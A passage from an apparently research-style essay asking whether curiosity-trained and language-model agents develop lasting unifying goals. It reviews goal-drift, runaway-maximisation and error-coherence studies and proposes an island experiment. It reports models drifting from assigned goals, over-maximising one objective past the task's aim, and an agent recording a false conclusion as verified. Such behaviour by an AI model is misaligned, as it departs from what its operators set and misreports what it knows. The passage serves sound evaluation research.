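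The agents built a Stonehenge, drew constellations and played basketball, and they most likely got these ideas from human writing. Szeider likewise thinks that training on human text is the most plausible explanation for his three patterns. The MIT team argues that memorised examples can't explain everything, because the agents learned facts about an unfamiliar world that helped them do better on later tasks. This is convincing evidence that they learned new skills, but not that their goals were new, since an agent that learns a new way to throw a cube could still have taken the idea of throwing it through a hoop from human text.

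Language models also did most of the labelling of behaviour on the island. Opus 4.7 sorted the activities of agents that also ran on Opus 4.7 into a fixed list of categories. It had to merge any activity shorter than five minutes into a neighbouring one, so the timelines look steadier than the behaviour was. The results also depended on which records the labelling model read. An analysis of the agents' final notes found that no Kimi agent reported drawing on the ground, but the catalogue, which also uses transcripts, describes a Kimi agent laying out a heptagon and a spiral.

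Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, found the behaviour striking but wanted more evidence about the processes behind it. She told *MIT Technology Review*, according to Infobae, that the models might really be playing but that the paper doesn't give enough information to establish it. Her caution applies at least as strongly to claims about goals. Whether drawing the figures on the ground was a unifying goal depends on what would have made the agent stop, which we can't learn by counting them.

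Even with better labelling, the behaviour of language-model agents without a task would be only indirect evidence about what training on curiosity produces, because developers train these models mainly to predict text and complete tasks, not to seek novelty. It is still useful evidence about these agents' aims.

### Whether agent 12 had a goal or a habit

Agent 12's drawings clearly meet the first mark of a unifying goal, persistence across time and resets. But the model was reminded of the theme every hour by its notes. At the start of each session, the program gave it its whole knowledge file and a one-line summary of every logged event. By the end, a fresh copy of the model was reading about two dozen drawings and the programs that had made them. A text predictor given such a long list is likely to add another item, whether or not it has any other reason to.

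Within sessions, Agent 12 did some things as a means to others. It scattered the cubes because they got in its way, and when a half-built figure trapped it, it lifted out a cube, walked through the gap and put the cube back. It did much less of this across sessions. It improved its methods and reused its programs, but it never spent an hour on something dull so that it could draw something better later. Because the island was reset every hour, it could only have prepared for later sessions by learning or by writing programs.

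The case is weakest on the third mark, control over which activities the agent takes up or refuses. Agent 12 mainly refused to climb. In its notes, it concluded that jumping was useless for getting over obstacles, marked this as verified, and advised its later self not to waste time on the hills. The conclusion was false, and every other agent learned to jump onto hills. If agent 12 had stopped climbing because it didn't help with the drawings, that would count as control by a goal. Instead, it had ruled out much of the island by mistake, and drawing on the ground was one of the few things left to do.

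On this evidence, the drawings were probably a habit that persisted because of the notes. The team could test this directly with its memory-editing method by deleting the false note about jumping, leaving the record of drawings in place, and restarting the agent. If the agent learned to climb and then stopped drawing, the habit would have depended on the false note. If it kept drawing, and climbed only when a hill was useful for a picture, we would have much better reason to say it had a goal.

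Agent 13 is a stronger candidate for having a unifying goal. It could climb, throw accurately and make new cubes, so it had more ways to spend its time, and it repeatedly used these skills to put trophies on hills. It also refused to take cubes from the Spire when that would have been convenient. But its notes, too, gave each new session information about past records, and it spent part of hour 8 producing about 200 cubes just to see how many it could make. Like the robot that protected its camera but wouldn't clear the rubble, agent 13 seems to have had an aim that guided some of its choices but not others.

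## What these studies could have detected

Agent 13 may have had a unifying goal, but nobody changed its island to see whether it would stop placing trophies. In most of the earlier experiments, the agents had little opportunity to show a unifying goal, or nothing to gain from having one, so the absence of such a goal is weak evidence that exploratory agents in general don't develop one.

### How far ahead the agents could gain from planning

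An agent with a discount factor γ has an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Burda and colleagues usually set γ for curiosity rewards to 0.99 in their random network distillation experiments, which gives a horizon of 100 steps. The first 100 steps receive about 63% of the total weight given to future rewards. A reward 1,000 steps away is multiplied by 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

Atari games run at 60 frames per second, and these agents held each action for four frames, so they made 15 decisions per second.

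| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Horizon in game time | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps (67 seconds) away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 7 seconds | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 67 seconds | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 11 minutes | 0.90 |

Suppose an agent can have a surprise worth 1 now, or do 1,000 steps of dull work to reach a bigger one. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, the bigger surprise has to be worth more than 23,000 to justify the work. With γ at 0.999, it only has to be worth about 2.7. Each step in XLand lasted longer, but 100 steps still took only 13 seconds.

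An agent with a short horizon can still get through 11 levels of Mario if each new screen is rewarding in itself.

Many of the agents also had almost no memory. In the study of 54 environments, Burda and colleagues gave the policy only the last four observations, which covered about a quarter of a second in the Atari games. Such an agent can't remember starting a project, so it can continue one only if the screen shows its progress. Some random network distillation agents had a longer memory. They did worse than agents without it with a discount factor of 0.99 for the game score, but better with 0.999. Remembering an unfinished project may be of little use to an agent that discounts the reward for finishing it to almost nothing.

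### What resets, erased memory and supplied goals hide

A study that resets the world after each episode cannot detect a project that takes longer than an episode, and one that erases the agent's memory cannot detect an aim held only there, such as one the agent reached by reflection. A study that supplies the goal cannot detect the agent's preferences, because an agent that would rather build and one that would rather climb will look the same if both are told to climb.

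Each cell in the table below shows first whether the study's design allowed that mark of a unifying goal to appear, and then whether the researchers checked for it.

| Design | Persistence | Means-end dependence | Control over new activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oudeyer's robots | Yes / yes | No / no | No / no |
| Curiosity-only game players | Within one game / no | Over a few seconds / no | Within one game / no |
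| POET's walkers | Yes / no | No / no | No / no |
| XLand's agents | Yes / partly | Within an episode / in a few recordings | Only in spare time / no |
| CURIOUS and MAGELLAN | Yes / partly | Not between goals / no | Only through the designers' rule / yes |
| Voyager | Yes, but the prompt asked for it / no | Yes, but the prompt asked for it / no | Yes, but the prompt asked for it / no |
| Szeider's ten-cycle runs | Briefly / yes | Briefly / no | Briefly / no |
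| The island agents | Yes / yes | Mostly within an hour / no | Yes / no |

Only the last two designs allowed all three marks to appear without asking for them in the prompt. In both, the researchers recorded what persisted but didn't test what it depended on, and the models had not been trained mainly to explore.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming it has a particular goal than by assuming it acts at random. The method imagines a range of model agents that all pursue the goal with different degrees of competence and are otherwise as random as possible. It then finds the one that best predicts the real agent. For a single decision, the score is

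MEG = max over levels of competence of the average of [log p(action) − log(1/n)]

where p(action) is the probability that the model agent gives to what the real agent did, and n is the number of actions available. For a series of decisions, the terms are added up.

In one example, cheese appears to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model agent also does so 80% of the time, and it gives the mouse's moves an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away, because the cheese's position predicts both mice's movements equally well.

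Researchers could test for unification by fitting one goal to everything an agent does, fitting separate goals to each period, and comparing the scores. Suppose a mouse always approaches the cheese on even days and always avoids it on odd days. It would score 0.69 every day if each day were fitted separately, but a fixed liking for cheese would score zero across all the days together. The researchers would have to restrict what the goal can refer to, since "approach the cheese on even days and avoid it on odd days" would fit perfectly. To test for a love of novelty, they would also have to let the goal refer to a record of where the mouse has been.

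The score falls when a goal is easy to satisfy. When MacDermott and colleagues widened the target in a small grid world from one square to four, optimal agents' scores for reaching the target fell, because more ways of behaving would have reached it. A broad aim such as seeing something new could have the same problem, since many kinds of behaviour satisfy it.

A theorem also limits how well the score can distinguish means from ends. If an agent can affect a final outcome only through some intermediate one, it will appear at least as directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the final one. This helps researchers find long-term goals, because an agent with a goal for next week must also appear to be aiming at the state of the world tomorrow. But if a mouse can get cheese only by opening a door, the score can't show that the mouse wants the door open only to get the cheese.

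The method has practical limits too. Researchers need to be able to run other policies in the same world, and the calculation may take too much computation in complex worlds. They also have to guess which outcomes might matter to the agent, so a low score may only mean that they guessed wrong.

### Reading goals inside the network and removing their use

Researchers could instead look for a goal in a network's internal activity. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that this could work better in unfamiliar situations, but in 2024 they considered such methods to be at an early stage. XLand's researchers could tell from internal activity whether the agent had met its current goal, but this doesn't show whether it had a lasting one. To test for a lasting goal, they would need to find the same signal during quite different activities, then alter it and see whether all those activities changed. Altering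 the signal is necessary because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its behavior.

A more direct test of whether an agent collects keys in order to open locks is to remove the locks and see if it still collects keys. But a policy with fixed weights and no memory may keep collecting them because it has no way to learn that the locks are gone.

Exploratory agents are also harder to test because any change to their world is new to them. An agent might leave its keys just to inspect where the lock used to be. Experimenters therefore also need to test an equally noticeable change that leaves the keys useful, and compare the results.

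### Goal drift in language-model agents

One experiment on language models comes close to this test. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 manage a simulated investment fund. In one version, the model's main goal was to reduce the carbon emissions of the companies it held, but it first had to make profits as a step towards that goal. Once the fund reached a set value, the model was supposed to switch to reducing emissions.

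The drift score measures how far the share of its budget that a model invests in line with its main goal falls below the share in a baseline run without the earlier phase. If the share is 80% in the baseline run and 60% after the earlier phase, the score is 0.2. A second score measures failure to sell the old, polluting stocks.

GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drift score for new investments never rose above zero in 240 runs, some of which had 64 steps of profit-seeking and over 90,000 tokens (word fragments) of history, though it sometimes kept a few of the old stocks. But when its goal was profit and messages urged it to cut emissions, its drift score was above 0.9 unless its instructions firmly told it to ignore everything else.

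Arike and colleagues found some evidence that a model that keeps seeking profit after profit has stopped being useful is copying its own earlier behaviour, rather than pursuing a new goal. Replacing the profit-seeking phase with filler text of the same length mostly produced much less drift. When random strings replaced the model's past responses, drift increased with the number of responses. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, but the explanation also fits agent 12, whose notes contained a long list of its own drawings.

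### Slides towards a single objective

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini could balance objectives over 100 steps. It used four tasks, with ten runs per model. In one task, the model had to keep two levels close to a target while random events pushed them up and down. Both models mostly succeeded with only one level, but with two they sometimes began to raise one without limit.

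In one run, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second level until it was more than 220 above its target. Anything more than 10 above the target incurred a penalty. In another run, it made almost every addition 5 larger than the one before. The additions reached 325 in a single step and left the level almost 11,000 too high.

Another task rewarded the model for building up two totals, with each unit worth less as its total grew. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 of its units per step into the first total from step 11 on. At the last step, those 10 units earned about 0.9 but would have earned about 6.3 in the second total.

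In these runs, the models kept going when their actions made the outcome worse by the task's own measure, so their behaviour didn't serve the stated aim. It still looks like unification because a single objective takes over everything. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that imitation of past actions may be part of the cause, along with a default tendency to maximise. They report examples, not overall rates, so we can't tell how common this behaviour was. Anyone testing exploratory agents would need to distinguish a lasting aim from this kind of repetition.

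### Whether errors are coherent or scattered

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models' errors are consistent, as they would be if a model pursued the wrong goal, or scattered. They gave models the same question at least 30 times in most tests and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error due to variance. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has an error-incoherence of 0, while one that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has an error-incoherence of 1, because its average answer is correct and all its error comes from variance.

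The tests covered science and general-knowledge questions, software bugs and questions about AI safety. Models became more incoherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models in the Qwen3 family, which went up to 32 billion parameters, were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but an agent that acts in the world usually can't undo its actions and average them.

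This is some evidence against Soares's expectation that steadiness comes with skill at long tasks. But it concerns errors on tasks with a correct answer, and an agent without a task has no such answer to measure bias against. Comparing separate runs can also miss unity within each run. The island agents all used the same model, and one drew figures for a day while another put trophies on hills. Their choices would count as scattered by this kind of measure, even if each agent had been devoted to its theme.

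### An experiment that could find a unifying goal

A better experiment seems feasible with existing tools. *Is this machine playing?* released its software for building simulated worlds. The software can save a world and its agent partway through a run and resume them later, so experimenters could copy an agent in the middle of a project and change the world for only one of the copies.

Researchers could start with copies of a small language model that keeps notes. They could train some copies with rewards for novelty and others with rewards for completing assigned tasks, all on the same varied set of islands, and give a third group no further training. With the discount factor γ at 0.9999, a reward 1,000 steps away would keep about 90% of its value. If training with such a long horizon proved too difficult, they could use 100-step projects and set γ to 0.999, which would keep the same proportion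 of the final reward. Training each kind of agent five times would help show whether the results were due to chance.

The test world would never reset, and the agents would keep their notes throughout. An unexplored island would lie across a channel, and building a causeway to it would take about 1,000 steps of hauling stones. A new gadget would appear every 100 steps. All the gadgets would be equally novel and easy to learn about, but only half of them would help with the hauling, as a cart would. The agents would have no task, and their prompt would not mention curiosity or the causeway.

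When an agent had built half the causeway, the experimenters would make two copies of the run. In one, the island across the channel would sink. In the other, an equally unfamiliar island somewhere else would sink. Removing the destination is better than opening a shortcut to it, because a shortcut would give the agent something new to visit. The measure would be

D = share of time spent hauling when the other island sinks − share when the destination sinks

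If the shares were 60% and 10%, D would be 0.5, and the agent would have been hauling mainly to reach the island. If D were close to zero, the agent would have been hauling out of habit or for its own sake. An agent that ignored the useless gadgets but learned to use the cart would also show the third mark of a unifying goal.

To test persistence, the experimenters would move the agents to new worlds with different long projects, such as digging a tunnel or building a boat. Some projects would lead to unexplored land and others to something else, such as a store of materials. Half the agents would lose their notes. If an agent without notes still preferred the projects that led to unexplored land, the preference would probably be in its weights.

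Higher scores in the novelty-trained group than in the other two would be evidence that training on novelty promotes unification. Similar scores in all three groups would suggest that the original language model already had the tendency. If few agents started the causeway, the experimenters would need to know whether the agents lacked the goal or the ability, so they would explicitly tell a fourth group to reach unexplored land. If that group also failed to build the causeway, or kept hauling after the destination sank, we could learn very little from a negative result in the other groups.
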